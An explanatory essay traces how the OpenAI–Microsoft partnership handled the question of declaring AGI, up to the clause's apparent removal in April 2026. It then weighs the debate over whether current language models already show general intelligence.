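Until April 2026, a verdict that AGI had been achieved could have ended valuable rights that Microsoft held under its partnership with OpenAI. The companies changed how they would decide this several times. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that their 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Profit is a poor test of general intelligence because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has also generated billions of dollars.

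OpenAI could originally decide on its own that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless. Microsoft's announcement didn't name the panel members, define AGI or specify a test for it.

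The two companies would have had opposite interests in the result, so every choice about samples, scoring rules and tools could have become a dispute about money. They seem to have removed that risk on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement contains no reference to AGI or the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. If they are right, the panel no longer has any role in these payments, and they were not affected when OpenAI's president claimed in September that AGI had arrived.

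Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have a similar condition. OpenAI says that Amazon will invest $15 billion, followed by another $35 billion once certain conditions are met. In its filing, Amazon withheld the milestone that could trigger the second payment. GeekWire notes that The Verge and others have speculated that it involves AGI, but nobody outside the deal has confirmed this.

### Has AGI already arrived?

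Some researchers think AI had passed a reasonable test of general intelligence by early 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, that critics demand more of machines than of people. No person knows everything or can do every kind of mental work, and people have false memories and biases. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so general intelligence can't require physical skill.

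Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The researchers say that leading language models have reached the first two, and that we would accept this as evidence of general intelligence in a person. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

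The best reply is that the same evidence supports a weaker conclusion about a machine. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

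Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. A benchmark that checked only the ratings would have missed this difference. Some of their other evidence is out of date. They play down AI's mathematical results as mostly recombining known techniques, but wrote before the much stronger results of autumn 2026.

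Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence can't require perfection. Their comparison with people is less convincing when applied to untested abilities, because an olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of a good memory in a model with uneven abilities than in a person. The critics' point about different mechanisms matters to a user only if those mechanisms lead to different behaviour somewhere, which better tests might reveal. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a more philosophical objection to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. More tests can't settle that objection, because they record only what a system does.

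Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Most people would say that a woman who can no longer form lasting memories still has general intelligence, although she would score zero for long-term memory storage and couldn't do most jobs. A machine with the same weakness could count as generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standard, but it would not be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, which requires a score of 100%. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for using "general intelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, and finds the question itself a bigger problem than their answer. A company choosing an assistant would still need to see the memory score, whichever label it accepted.
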